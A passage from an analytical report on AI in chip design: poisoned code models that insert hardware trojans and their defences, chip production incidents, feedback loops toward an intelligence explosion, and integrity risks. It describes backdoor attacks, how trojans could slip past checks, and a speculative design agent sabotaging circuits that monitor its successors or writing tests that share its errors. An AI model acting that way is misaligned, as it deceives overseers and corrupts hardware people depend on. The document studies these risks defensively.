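Much of the benefit came from ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on trusted examples without a teacher cut the attack success rate from 91% to 30%, and adding the teacher reduced it to 16%. For a company with a few thousand trusted designs, ordinary fine-tuning would be a cheap first step, but the model would still write trojans far too often.

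Another language model judged whether each circuit contained a trojan. A second judge gave the same overall rate in one setting, and people who inspected a sample agreed with the labels over 90% of the time. The researchers do not report how often the judge flagged trojans in code from an unpoisoned model. Most of the remaining cases involved changes to the circuit's function, which an accidental bug can resemble. Since the repaired models failed more than half of the VerilogEval tasks, some of the 16% may be ordinary errors.

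The attack was also unusually crude. Trojans made up 80% of the examples used to poison the models, which became noticeably worse at writing correct code. A customer who ran VerilogEval on the poisoned CodeV-R1 before buying it would have seen a score of 29.5% instead of the normal 57.1%, and would probably have rejected the model. Yang and colleagues poisoned only 5% of the training data in their main experiment, and their compromised models passed tests about as often as clean ones. Researchers have not yet tested RTLGuard on a backdoor that well hidden, or with a teacher model whose own training data an attacker has tampered with.

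### From small models to commercial chips

These experiments are most relevant to companies that fine-tune an open model to run on their own computers. Some companies, including Nvidia, adapt models to chip design themselves. The experiments show that a modest amount of bad data can corrupt such a model, and that a corrupted model can still score well for correct code. Companies should record where every training example came from and keep unreviewed public code out of the final training set, since the 2026 filter was too weak to clean it up afterwards.

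These results are weaker evidence about the commercial agents that now write RTL. The models tested had at most 14 billion parameters and mostly scored between 30% and 50% on VerilogEval, whereas current models score above 90% on several older RTL tests when they can use design tools. Size alone does not seem to make a model safer. In Yang and colleagues' tests of one model family, the attack success rate without a defence rose from 79% at 0.5 billion parameters to 94% at 14 billion. But a leading model also learns from far more data than the 1,000 to 12,000 examples used to fine-tune the models here, and its maker controls the final training. These results are not enough to estimate how much poisoned RTL an attacker would need to get into that data.

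The scores for correct code are uncertain as well. Knechtel and colleagues cite a study that found signs of VerilogEval's tasks in the training data of most commercial models it examined. If the open models were also trained on these tasks, their answers may have been partly memorised. A defence could then leave VerilogEval scores unchanged but still worsen the code a model writes for a new circuit.

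The circuits are also small. VerilogEval's tasks are single modules, while a commercial block can run to thousands of lines and interact with dozens of others. A larger design has more places to hide a trojan, but it also goes through independent verification, code review and checks on unexplained logic. None of the three studies put its compromised code through a commercial verification process, so an attack success rate of 90% shows only how often the model wrote a trojan. The studies did not measure how many of those trojans would have ended up in a manufactured chip.

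In all these experiments, people planted the bad behaviour. None shows a model corrupting chips on its own, and the defences might not help much if one did. Semantic Consensus Decoding, for example, looks for code that depends on suspicious wording in the request, so it would miss a flaw that the model added whatever the wording.

A chip company could run a more informative test than any of these, entirely in simulation. One team would secretly poison a current model with a small amount of data, and another would try to protect the model without knowing the trigger or even whether the model was compromised. The company would then run the resulting code and code from a clean model through its normal verification process, and count the trojans the process missed and the good designs it wrongly rejected.

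## Case reports of errors that escaped checks in chip production

In each of the documented incidents below, a problem in chip production got past the check that should have caught it. Somebody noticed only later, when machines stopped, yields fell, computers gave wrong answers or an outside firm took a product apart. The published accounts do not name machine learning as a cause of any of these incidents, but the cases are still useful because a learned system's mistakes would have to get past many of the same checks.

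### Malware on a new machine

On the evening of 3 August 2018, computers and machines in TSMC's Taiwanese fabs began to malfunction. TSMC (2018) explained two days later that staff had made a mistake while installing software for a new machine, and that a virus spread once the machine was connected to the company's network. The malware was already on the machine when it arrived, and TSMC later admitted that its firewalls had not stopped the spread. SecurityWeek linked the infection to WannaCry, ransomware that had infected more than 200,000 users worldwide the year before. Nothing in TSMC's account suggests that anyone targeted the company.

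TSMC does not say how long the machine had been connected before the malware was discovered, but it was probably not long because this kind of malware has obvious effects. The company had all its machines working again by 6 August. It booked a loss of NT$2.6 billion (US$85 million) and expected to make up the delayed shipments in the following quarter.

The main remedy was an automated system that prevents staff from installing an unprotected machine. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said the company had installed tens of thousands of machines before without this happening, according to ITPro's *TSMC cyber attack was apparently caused by WannaCry* (2018). Wei concluded that mistakes are inevitable and that the new safeguard should not depend on people. This is a good argument for automating checks with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a machine has the required protection, but a weaker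 one for automating checks that depend on somebody noticing something odd. The industry has since written security standards for new fab equipment.

### A bad batch of photoresist

TSMC's next large loss came from a faulty batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that a fab puts on a wafer before printing a pattern. TSMC (2019) found that a supplier had treated one component of the batch abnormally, which created a foreign polymer and damaged 12- and 16-nanometre wafers at Fab 14B in Tainan. According to the Taipei Times (2019), TSMC called the supplier "well-performing", and that reputation may be why nobody had tested the batch more closely.

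The company discovered the problem on 19 January 2019, when it found abnormal yields. It has not said when it started using the batch. It responded by tightening control of incoming materials and adding inspections during production, so its existing checks at those stages had presumably failed to detect the polymer. The sensors on a fab's machines might also have failed to detect it, since a contaminated chemical may not change a machine's temperature or pressure. A virtual metrology model that relied on those sensors could have kept predicting normal wafers, much like the biased thickness prediction in process control.

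Estimates of the damage varied widely. An earlier report in the Taipei Times (2019) said about 10,000 wafers were affected, but TSMC declined to comment on that figure. The company later said the incident would cut first-quarter revenue by about US$550 million. That would be US$55,000 per wafer if 10,000 were affected, several times any plausible price for wafers of that generation, so the real number was probably much higher. TSMC also said it had scrapped more wafers than it first expected.

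Chang, Wu and Huang (2019) reported a preliminary loss of NT$6.1 billion, but TSMC eventually booked NT$3.4 billion, or about US$110 million. The company planned to replace the scrapped wafers in the second quarter and pulled some other production forward. In its first-quarter results, TSMC (2019) put the net effect at about 3.5% of revenue.

### Intel's voltage requests

A fault in Intel's 13th- and 14th-generation desktop processors reached customers. A modern processor signals to the motherboard how much voltage it needs, and in these processors the microcode, which is updatable low-level software inside the processor, sometimes requested too much. High voltage and heat aged a circuit that distributes the clock signal. The damaged processors then needed more voltage to work reliably, and many began to crash.

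Hannaford, in *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update*, lists four ways this could happen:

| Source of the stress | Intel's remedy |
|---|---|
| Motherboard settings that exceeded Intel's guidance | Recommended default settings |
| An algorithm that kept some processors in high-performance states when they were already hot | Microcode update, June 2024 |
| An algorithm that requested high voltages too often and for too long | Microcode update, August 2024 |
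| Requests for raised voltage while the processor was idle or lightly loaded | Microcode update, September 2024 |

Intel later released yet another update, after reports from computers that had run for days with little to do.

Hannaford does not identify a test that should have caught the fault. Tests on new processors could easily miss it because the damage builds up in use. Customers found it, and its symptoms were misleading. RAD Game Tools' *Intel Processor Instability Causing Oodle Decompression Failures* (2024) warns that the fault can produce an "out of video memory" message, which would lead most people to blame the graphics card. Intel began selling the 13th generation in October 2022. One customer who commented on Hannaford's post had returned a processor in January 2024, about eight months before Intel confirmed the root cause.

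RAD Game Tools adds that the wear is irreversible, so the updates help only if the owner installs them before the crashes start. Owners of damaged processors need replacements. Hannaford gives no cost for the replacements.

The case is relevant to any software that chooses settings within limits, although it involved no machine learning. Intel said the August update restricted requests above 1.55 volts. Engineers might put a similar hard limit around a learned controller. The limit was sensible, but Intel still needed two more updates. A limit protects the hardware only if engineers know which settings are harmful, and Intel's engineers were still working that out when the August update was released.

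### Processors that give wrong answers silently

Some processors pass every factory test and then occasionally make a mistake without crashing or reporting an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption. It usually comes from a physical fault in one chip, whereas Intel's voltage problem came from code that many chips shared. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a case where rows went missing from a database.

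*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed rates of missed defects, from Google's data centres. About 5,000 chips per million have defects that factory tests missed, compared with an industry target of 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million silently corrupt data, with rates on individual computing platforms ranging from 318 to 1,857. Newer generations get more factory testing but have not clearly improved. Meta (2025) also reports about one such fault per thousand devices, which would mean about 16 faults in a cluster of 16,000 AI processors.

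Factory tests miss these chips partly because the tests are short. Mitra and colleagues say that manufacturers often consider it impractical to test a chip for more than several minutes. When Google inserted checks into thousands of AI training jobs, the median defective accelerator produced about 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 1,100 hours. Five minutes of the same work would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching that chip. Factory tests do better than this because engineers design them to provoke faults, but to catch such a chip within minutes, they must provoke faults far more often than the training work did.

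On one widely used Google server platform, a few days of testing before the machines entered service found only 12% of the defective ones. Later tests found another 29%, and suspicious events such as crashes revealed 49%. Checks that software teams had built into critical services caught the remaining 10%.

A single fault can take more than a year to trace. Rubrik's *When a CPU Instruction Lies* (2026) describes how the data-security company investigated decryption failures for that long before attributing them to one faulty instruction on one rented cloud machine. Rubrik had an error message to follow because its encryption included a check on the data. In AI training, by contrast, a faulty chip can send a wrong but plausible number to the rest of the cluster, and Meta warns that training may then appear to progress without the model improving.

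*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Engineers started ten training runs from the same saved point, and the model's measured error jumped in six of them, usually at different steps. A bug in the code would normally have caused the jump at the same step in every run, so the engineers suspected the hardware and eventually confirmed that a graphics processor was defective.

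Standard synthetic tests missed more than 60% of the 23 defective processors that Zheng and colleagues studied. When the team repeated the calculation that had raised the alarm, some faults appeared every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million repetitions. To diagnose a fault, ByteDance now splits a cluster in half, gives both halves the same data and looks for the first place where their results differ. The company has dealt with 40 incidents this way, and diagnosis now takes under an hour instead of days.

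Google and ByteDance disagree about what causes these errors. Mitra and colleagues blame manufacturing defects, including some that cause errors only after weeks or months of use. ByteDance found a quarter of its cases before deployment and 40% around a year afterwards, and Zheng and colleagues attribute the later cases to wear. Their sample is small and their processors ran unusually heavy workloads, so each explanation may be right for the machines it covers. The cause matters because better factory tests would do little to prevent errors in chips that wear out later.

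*ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer test from Stanford and Google, which modifies ordinary programs so that the same processor runs an instruction twice with the same inputs and compares the answers. The answers can differ on a defective chip because its electrical state and recent work change from moment to moment. On over 3,000 servers that Google already suspected or knew to be defective, these comparisons exposed 39% more bad servers than the checks already in the same programs. Of the 100 defective servers the team analysed, only one produced its error in a test of a single instruction. Most of the others needed longer sequences or whole programs, so a short list of standard tests is unlikely to solve the problem.

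### TSMC dies in Huawei processors

US export rules bar TSMC from making advanced chips for the Chinese company Huawei, but in October 2024 it came to light that a die made by TSMC was inside a Huawei processor. According to heise online's *Surprise*, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that analyses electronics, found the die after buying a Huawei accelerator card and grinding down its Ascend 910B processor. The Japan Times (2024) reports that TechInsights told TSMC before publishing, and that TSMC then notified the US Commerce Department.

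TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TechSpot, citing Reuters, reports a suspicion that Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC as an ordinary customer would. Screeners normally check who is placing the order and what the chip is for. The US government did not blacklist Sophgo until January 2025, according to Verdict, so checking the customer's name against that list before then would not have flagged it. The teardown started with a finished Huawei product, so it did not depend on what Sophgo had told TSMC.

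Public accounts do not include the date the first of these dies left the fab, but the scheme must have run for some time. TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe* (2025) cites analysts who estimate that there were nearly 3 million matching chips, and reports that the penalty could exceed $1 billion because the rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the transactions.

Stopping the shipments did not recover the dies already delivered. TechInsights (2025) examined Huawei's next processor, the 910C, in August 2025, and TSMC said the processor contained the same die as before, according to Notebookcheck.

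Seagate accepted a $300 million penalty in 2023 for shipping over $1.1 billion worth of hard drives to Huawei, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). This export case was simpler than Sophgo's because Huawei was the buyer, so nobody had to take a product apart to identify it. Software that checks orders against a list of restricted buyers could flag a sale like Seagate's, but it needs another source of information to catch one like Sophgo's.

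### How a deliberate alteration would differ

All these problems were found by means other than the check that missed them. The same evidence would be much less reliable for detecting deliberate changes to a chip.

| Case | What missed it | What revealed it | Would this expose a hidden alteration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | Installation procedure and firewalls | Malfunctioning machines | Only if the attacker disrupted production |
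| Photoresist | Probably material controls and inspection | Abnormal yield | Not if the altered chips still passed their tests |
| Intel processors | Probably tests on new chips | Customers' crashes | Not if the trigger was rare enough |
| Silent corruption | Factory tests | Later tests, crashes and checks in software | Not if every copy gave the same wrong answer |
| Huawei dies | Customer screening | A teardown | Perhaps, if the investigators knew what the circuit should look like |

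ByteDance's method of comparing chips works because a defect affects one processor but not its neighbours. A hardware trojan in the design would be in every copy, so both halves of the cluster would produce the same wrong number and the comparison would pass. Repeating an instruction on one chip has a similar weakness. Vavelidou and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not detect an error that is the same every time, and a trojan that responds to a particular input could produce such an error. A company could compare its results with those from a different chip design, but different designs often round numbers differently, so it would have to tell a trojan's small alteration from normal rounding differences.

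Only in the Huawei case did somebody apparently set out to deceive the people doing the checking. Nobody altered a chip, but the deception seems to have lasted until an outside firm paid to examine the product physically. An alteration would be harder to find, because TechInsights only had to recognise TSMC's work, whereas finding a trojan would require comparing the circuit with a trusted copy of the design.

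### Incidents that never become public

TSMC disclosed the malware and photoresist incidents because both were large enough to affect its quarterly results. A smaller loss would probably have stayed private. TSMC first commented publicly on the photoresist nine days after the discovery, when a Taiwanese news site had already reported the problem. On 29 January, 凌 (2019), in *TSMC*, reported the company's assurance that its revenue forecast would not change, but TSMC lowered the forecast on 15 February. It may not have finished counting the damaged wafers when it gave the assurance.

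Intel had a separate manufacturing problem, oxidation in the vertical connections between a chip's wiring layers. Wccftech's *Intel Identified CPU Oxidation Issue In Late-2022* quotes the company as saying it communicates publicly when the risk to customers exceeds its own quality thresholds. Intel confirmed the oxidation in 2024, after technology news outlets had raised it. According to Notebookcheck, Intel linked only a small number of the crashes to this defect. Outsiders could not check the threshold or the number, though Intel's account of the crashes may well be true.

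Often the manufacturer doesn't know the cause either. Google sends fewer than 10% of its defective chips back for detailed analysis, because replacing a chip is cheaper than diagnosing it. Mitra and colleagues report that in 36% of those cases the vendor could not reproduce the fault, even though Google had picked chips that seemed worth investigating. If a learned controller made one batch of chips slightly weaker, Google would replace the ones that failed, and probably nobody would connect the failures with the controller.

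Silent data corruption is the best documented of these problems because Google, Meta and ByteDance, which buy and run enormous numbers of processors, have published what they found. Process control inside a fab has no comparable outside observer, since customers see the finished chips but not the settings that produced them.

A lack of publicly known incidents involving machine learning would therefore be weak evidence of safety. Suppose each incident had a 2% chance of becoming public with its cause correctly identified. If 30 had happened, there would be a 55% chance that none had become public this way (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). With 150 incidents, that chance would fall to about 5%, so a lack of reports would be fairly good evidence against 150 incidents but almost none against a few dozen. The true chance of disclosure is unknown, and could easily be lower than 2% for a loss too small to affect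 quarterly results.

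## Arguments about AI influence over its own hardware supply

Faults, accidents and human deception caused the publicly known incidents in chip production. A further concern is that AI models now help design the chips that later models will run on, which could speed up AI progress or make the chips less trustworthy. These two possibilities need different evidence because either could happen without the other, though people often treat them as one. Faster design alone probably won't speed up AI much, because manufacturing still takes about a year. The concern about trustworthiness is stronger, mainly because of errors and attacks, and a single corrupted design could do harm even if AI progress were slow.

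### Three feedback loops

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in machine intelligence. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, divides this idea into three feedback loops.

| Loop | What AI would do | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone keeps accelerating | Room for growth |
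|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improve algorithms, training data and ways of using models | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Take over research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to bring new technology into fabs and make the chips | 65% | 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Build and run fabs with robots, starting from the mining of raw materials | Years to build a fab | 80% | 10⁵ times |

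The last column is in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra computing power. The software figure is especially uncertain, and the essay's summary gives one ten times higher. The current kind of chip can improve only about a hundredfold. The rest of the gain from chip technology would require hardware close to a physical limit on how little energy a calculation can use. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together and 90% for all three loops. It calls its numbers very rough, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

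Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, because AI companies can generate the necessary training data themselves. Chip research is harder to automate because its experts mostly work at other companies, pass on much of their knowledge in person and test their ideas in physical experiments. Chip production would come last because it also needs advanced robots.

Work in the chip-technology loop moves at very different speeds. An AI agent can test a change to a circuit in a simulator the same day, but ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, has to build a new machine and install it in a fab before anyone benefits. Most of the evidence that AI contributes to chip technology comes from circuit design, which is the faster kind of work.

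Whether a loop accelerates depends on how much progress a given amount of research produces. Let r be the number of times AI's output doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Suppose the last doubling of total research took a year. The next doubling requires twice as much new research, but AI now works 2^r times as fast, so the time needed is

2/2^r = 2^(1−r) years

With r at 1.2, the central estimate Forethought cites for software, the next doubling takes 0.87 years and the one after that 0.76. With r at 0.8, the next doubling takes 1.15 years and progress slows. The range for software, 0.4 to 3.6, includes both acceleration and slowdown.

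For chips, Forethought estimates from historical data that r is about 5. The formula gives only 23 days for the next doubling, although a wafer spends an average of 12 weeks in the fab. A high r shows that research is productive, but manufacturing delays determine how fast the loop can run.

The figure of 5 doublings of output also assumes that every input to research doubles, including laboratories and trial wafers, but AI mainly supplies the thinking. In a simple model where thinking accounts for a share s of the results, doubling only the thinking gives 5 × s doublings of output, so the loop accelerates only if s is above 20%. Forethought expects thinking alone to have a large enough effect, which is plausible for circuit design but less so for research that has to wait for experiments.

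### The effect of faster design

Suppose a chip takes 18 months to design and another 12 to get from tape-out into a data centre. These figures are realistic, since TSMC gives about 18 months as a typical development cycle and Jalapeño's first deployment is planned for about 13 months after its tape-out. If AI cuts design to 12 months, the whole cycle falls from 30 months to 24, and new generations come 1.25 times as often. Even if design took no time, they would come only 2.5 times as often.

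If each chip generation does twice as much computing per dollar as the last, computing per dollar improves by about 32% a year on a 30-month cycle and 41% on a 24-month cycle. Forethought cites an estimate that effective compute, which counts better software and more spending as well as better chips, has recently grown about tenfold a year. Shortening the cycle from 30 to 24 months would raise that to about 10.7-fold.

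Chip companies also develop several generations at once, so they can release new products more often than the full cycle suggests. In August 2026, OpenAI had a second-generation chip well into development and a third taking shape before the first had entered service. A company can do this by hiring more engineers, with or without AI. But overlapping generations doesn't shorten the wait before a better chip can help design its successors, and the feedback loop depends on that wait.

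The quality of a design can matter more than the speed of designing it. An agent that cut design from 18 months to 12 would save the company six months, but one extra revision would cancel that saving by adding about five to seven months of repeated manufacturing. Preventing one revision would therefore save about as much time as the faster design work. Most custom chips need several attempts, so better verification could save a lot of time, but current agents still verify designs badly.

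OpenAI's models can improve hardware performance sooner by rewriting the programs that run on existing chips than by helping to design new ones. OpenAI reports that AI-written code for selected parts of one of its open models ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast on Jalapeño as code by human experts. If those parts took up half of the running time, the whole model would run about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. The company can use that gain immediately, without new masks or wafers. A developer could also train eight models in succession during one 24-month chip cycle if each took three months, the figure Forethought uses. If AI dramatically speeds up its own progress in the next few years, it is therefore more likely to do so through software than through new chips.

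### AI developers with chip programmes

To close the chip-technology loop, a company must use models to help design chips and then run its own models on those chips. Google has the longest record of doing this. It trains its models on its own TPUs and has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of them. AlphaEvolve's reported contribution was one small change to a circuit.

OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that the models it offers to users were helping to improve the infrastructure for future models. By then, samples of its Jalapeño chip were running GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model, in the laboratory. But this loop can't have contributed much yet, because Jalapeño was due to enter service at the end of 2026, with the second generation already well advanced. The third generation is probably the first that OpenAI could design from the start with models running on its own chips. Jalapeño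 is also an inference chip, and OpenAI still plans to use accelerators from Nvidia and others for both training and inference.

It is unclear how much OpenAI's models sped up the design. *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut typical development time in half. OpenAI partly credits Broadcom's expertise and close work between its own software and hardware engineers, and says its models sped up "parts of" the process. If, for example, OpenAI cut an 18-month design phase to nine months and AI was responsible for a third of the saving, AI would have shortened the 30-month cycle by three months, and new chip generations would arrive 1.11 times as often.

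In November, OpenAI gave more detail about what it calls its models' "expert-level" improvements to Jalapeño's arithmetic circuits. It also described gains on AMD's hardware and better designs for RISC-V processor cores, which use an open standard that anybody can build on. The work with AMD means OpenAI's models now influence another company's AI hardware as well as OpenAI's own.

OpenAI's models may soon reach many more companies. On 30 September, Synopsys (2026) announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI to develop GPT-Synopsys. *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026) describes it as a specialised model that will operate chip-design tools. *OpenAI 同新思达成合作，共同开发 GPT-Synopsys 芯片设计模型* (杨, 2026) explains that engineers will give its agents a design goal. The agents will repeatedly run the tools, interpret the results and change the design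 before handing verified results to the engineers for review. OpenAI will license Synopsys' tools to develop the model, and the companies will share the revenue.

Forethought expects chip research to be slow to automate partly because it lacks automatic feedback. The licence weakens that reason because Synopsys' tools can score an agent's designs, though they can't replace experiments on new manufacturing processes.

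Anthropic appears to be at an earlier stage, and the evidence comes from press reports. On 2 July 2026, *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* (Constantin, 2026) reported early talks and no commitment to a design. Twelve days later, *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer* (Zafar, 2026) cited unnamed sources in reporting that Samsung had secured the manufacturing contract. By August, *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 2026) described the company as helping to design inference chips. Nobody appears to have published an account of what Anthropic's Claude models contribute to the design.

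Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are also developing custom chips, according to *Samsung eyes marquee AI win as Anthropic explores custom chip beyond Nvidia* (Li, 2026). Goldie and Mirhoseini, who led the AlphaChip work at Google, founded the start-up Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 to automate chip design. Its stated aim is for AI and its hardware to improve each other. The company's plans show that experienced chip researchers take this feedback loop seriously, but they are not evidence that it works.

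Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not own advanced chip fabs, so each needs other companies to complete a feedback loop in which AI improves the chips it runs on. Forethought concludes that an intelligence explosion driven partly by chips would spread power more widely than one driven by software alone, because countries such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands control essential steps. Those companies and countries could also slow the loop or inspect what passes through it.

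### Three conditions for an integrity risk

A system creates an integrity risk only if three conditions hold: it has access to a decision that matters, something causes a bad decision (an error, an attacker or an unintended aim), and the checks miss the result. The table applies these conditions to four systems.

| System | Access to a decision that matters | Most plausible cause | Could checks miss the result? |
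|---|---|---|---|
| Fab scheduler | Order and timing of lots, but not the circuit | Error, or a reward that ignores waiting time | Large delays are obvious; a small, steady bias against one product is not |
| Process controller | Machine settings for every wafer | Biased predictions, or an attacker who falsifies sensor data | Yes, for weeks if the fab measures few wafers |
| Layout optimiser | Positions of blocks, but not the logic | Error, or an attacker who alters the tool | Sign-off catches broken layouts but not slightly worse ones |
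| Design agent | Circuit code, and often the tests for it | Misread specification, poisoned training data or an unintended aim | Yes, if the tests share the mistake or the trigger is rare |

The design agent is most likely to meet all three conditions, because it can influence both the circuit and the tests. A process controller has access to every wafer, but its errors usually leave physical traces that a fab can find by measuring more wafers.

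A suspicious pattern in a scheduler's behavior may not reveal its cause. Suppose a fab's scheduler began to finish AI accelerators faster than other chips. It is much more likely that managers gave the most profitable lots a higher weight than that the scheduler acquired an unintended preference for AI hardware. To tell which happened, an investigator would have to compare how the scheduler treated the lots with the priorities that managers had set.

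### The case for scepticism

Most learned systems in chip production could not have an aim that concerns AI. Micron's scheduling agents only set weights, and AlphaChip only positions blocks. Neither has any representation of language models or of its own future. Such systems can still make mistakes, and attackers can corrupt them.

Chip design would also be a very slow way for a more capable model to pursue an unintended aim. A change to a circuit would take effect more than a year after tape-out, and the developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then. A coding agent with access to a data centre's software could act on such an aim within minutes.

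It is also hard to see what the model would gain from a hidden change to an accelerator, which mostly multiplies large tables of numbers. The change could make the chip produce wrong results or fail, but that sabotage would not help the model. To favour one AI system over another, the circuit would have to detect that system from the numbers passing through it, and those numbers change with every new model.

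Several companies also handle each chip. OpenAI, Broadcom, TSMC and Celestica all work on the Jalapeño chip, for example, and each has a strong financial reason to find faults before production. If three independent checks each miss 10% of problems, only one problem in 1,000 gets past all three.

Slow manufacturing also counts against the speed argument. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on automating AI research, says the pace of chip fabrication could be the limit on AI progress, though it calls a stall unlikely.

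### Where the sceptical case is weaker

Unlike narrow optimisers, general-purpose language models can reason about AI hardware, because they learn from text that discusses AI companies, accelerators and earlier language models. They could therefore have an aim involving hardware, but this is not evidence that any model does. Language models are also becoming part of hardware work. OpenAI already uses its Codex agent to write programs for Jalapeño, and GPT-Synopsys will bring OpenAI's technology into chip design tools.

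Forethought thinks AI could also reduce the manufacturing delays, for example by inventing quicker ways to build fabs. It cites fruit flies, whose numbers can double within days, as proof that nature can multiply computing matter quickly. It concedes that, unlike a chip, a fly's brain can't run many kinds of software. The example suggests that physics permits much faster production, but nobody knows how to make chips that fast.

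Even if the delays remain, they make integrity problems worse. By the time customers discover a subtle flaw in one generation, the same design agent may have repeated it in the next two. OpenAI was already working on two more generations before Jalapeño's first deployment.

The companies that handle a chip also check different things. TSMC's standard checks, for example, cover a circuit's layout but not its purpose. If OpenAI's engineers and agents have misread a requirement, Broadcom could accurately turn the mistaken design into a physical one, and TSMC could manufacture it without error. If three independent checks each miss 10% of the mistakes they test for, a functional mistake has a 0.1% chance of getting through when all three test the chip's function, but a 10% chance when only one does.

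Companies are also automating the checks. At Anthropic, a Claude model reads every proposed code change before it can take effect. In a test on past changes, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had missed these bugs, so the reviewer is useful, but it would have missed most of them too. The essay also warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with the code Claude writes. A chip company in that position will be tempted to drop some of the human checks.

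An agent that makes fewer mistakes than engineers could still let more of them reach the finished chip. Suppose engineers introduce 1,000 mistakes into a design and independent tests miss 1% of them, so 10 remain. If an agent introduces only 200 but also writes the tests, and the tests miss 10% because it wrote them with the same misunderstandings, 20 remain. A company should therefore judge an agent by the number of mistakes that remain after testing as well as by the number it makes.

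### Shared dependence on a few suppliers

Many chip designers rely on the same few companies. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens supply most of the important design software, and all three use Nvidia's technology in their agents. *OpenAI's First Custom AI Chip 'Jalapeño' Built With Broadcom* (Mitchell, 2026) points out that Broadcom works on both OpenAI's chip and Google's TPUs. Most designers of advanced chips also depend on TSMC, which uses Nvidia's processors. If Anthropic chooses Samsung, AI developers will depend slightly less on TSMC, but no less on the design-software suppliers.

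Banerjee, who works on computing policy at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, defines AI integrity as meaning that nobody has secretly or without authorisation modified an AI system in a way that could compromise its behaviour. To show what shared dependence on one model could lead to, Banerjee describes a hypothetical scenario set in 2028, in which a few coding agents write about 95% of new code at leading American technology companies. Chinese intelligence operatives poison one agent's training data so that it adds subtle security flaws to American software. The agent's developer takes nine months to discover the problem, and by then nobody can tell which code is safe.

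Banerjee doubts that an attack this broad would go unnoticed. A trigger that fires in any American codebase would probably show up in testing. A more obscure trigger would be harder to detect but would affect less software. Suppose the developer tests a model on 10,000 tasks. A trigger present in one task in 100 would appear about 100 times, but one present in one task in a million would have a 1% chance of appearing.

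An attacker who targeted chip design would face less of a trade-off between secrecy and reach, because one accelerator design can end up in millions of identical chips. A trigger that fires in a single project, perhaps on the name of one circuit block, could still affect a large share of a company's computing. The attacker would need to know that name in advance and get the altered circuit past verification.

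When chip companies share a design model, corruption is more likely to affect many of them at once, even if the average number of corrupted designs stays the same. Suppose ten companies each use a different model, and each model has an independent 1% chance of being corrupt. On average, 0.1 companies would have a corrupt model, and the chance that all ten would is practically zero. If they all use the same model, the average is still 0.1, but there is a 1% chance that all ten are affected. Buyers could not then switch to a safe competitor, and comparing two companies' chips might not reveal the problem.

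A shared model also has more people watching it. If each of the ten companies has an independent 5% chance of noticing the corruption, the chance that at least one notices it is about 40%. The others benefit only if that company tells them, and chip companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet about flaws in their designs.

### Evidence for each premise

The arguments about speed and integrity rely on premises with very different support.

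| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| AI models already contribute to AI chips | Good: Google and OpenAI both report specific contributions |
| These contributions greatly shorten the chip cycle | Weak: OpenAI does not separate its models' effect from other causes |
| Chip progress would keep accelerating if AI took over the research | Conjecture based on historical trends |
| Attackers can corrupt models that write circuits | Good for small open models; untested for leading commercial ones |
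| Errors can pass every check before delivery | Good: Intel's voltage fault and silent data corruption both reached customers |
| Deliberate alterations can pass every check before delivery | Plausible, but without a public case involving a design model |
| Many companies depend on the same few suppliers | Good for design software and manufacturing; GPT-Synopsys could extend it to models |
| A model will use chip design to pursue an aim of its own | Conjecture: no publicly known case |

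Researchers could start to test the last premise without manufacturing anything, by asking a design agent to write circuits that record how an accelerator is running. In half of the tasks, they would specify that the chip will run and monitor the agent's own successors, and in the other half that it will run a weather model. If the circuits for monitoring the successors had more faults, that would suggest the chip's stated purpose affected the agent's work. With about 300 tasks in each half, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a rise in faulty circuits from 20% to 30%. A null result would be less informative, because a capable model might recognise the test.

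## Existing rules and options for monitoring

A fab can usually retrain a model without telling its customers, because the main rules on change notices let the chipmaker judge whether a change could affect the product. The security standards for fab machines barely cover learned models, and the AI laws discussed below do not mention chip production. Fabs and their customers could fill much of this gap themselves. Several checks require few resources and would be useful as long as the system being checked does not influence which lots or designs people examine.

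### Change notices to customers

A company that has tested its product with chips from one process needs to know when that process changes. The general standard for notifying customers of such changes is J-STD-046, and its current edition is JEDEC's *Customer Notification Standard for Product/Process Changes by Electronic Product Suppliers* (2025). Suppliers apply the standard through their own policies. Altera's *Quality Policies* commit the company to assessing how a change affects a product's form, fit and function, and to giving at least 90 days' notice of a process change. Under NXP's *Change Management and Customer Communication*, a customer who does not acknowledge a notice within 30 days is considered to have accepted the change.

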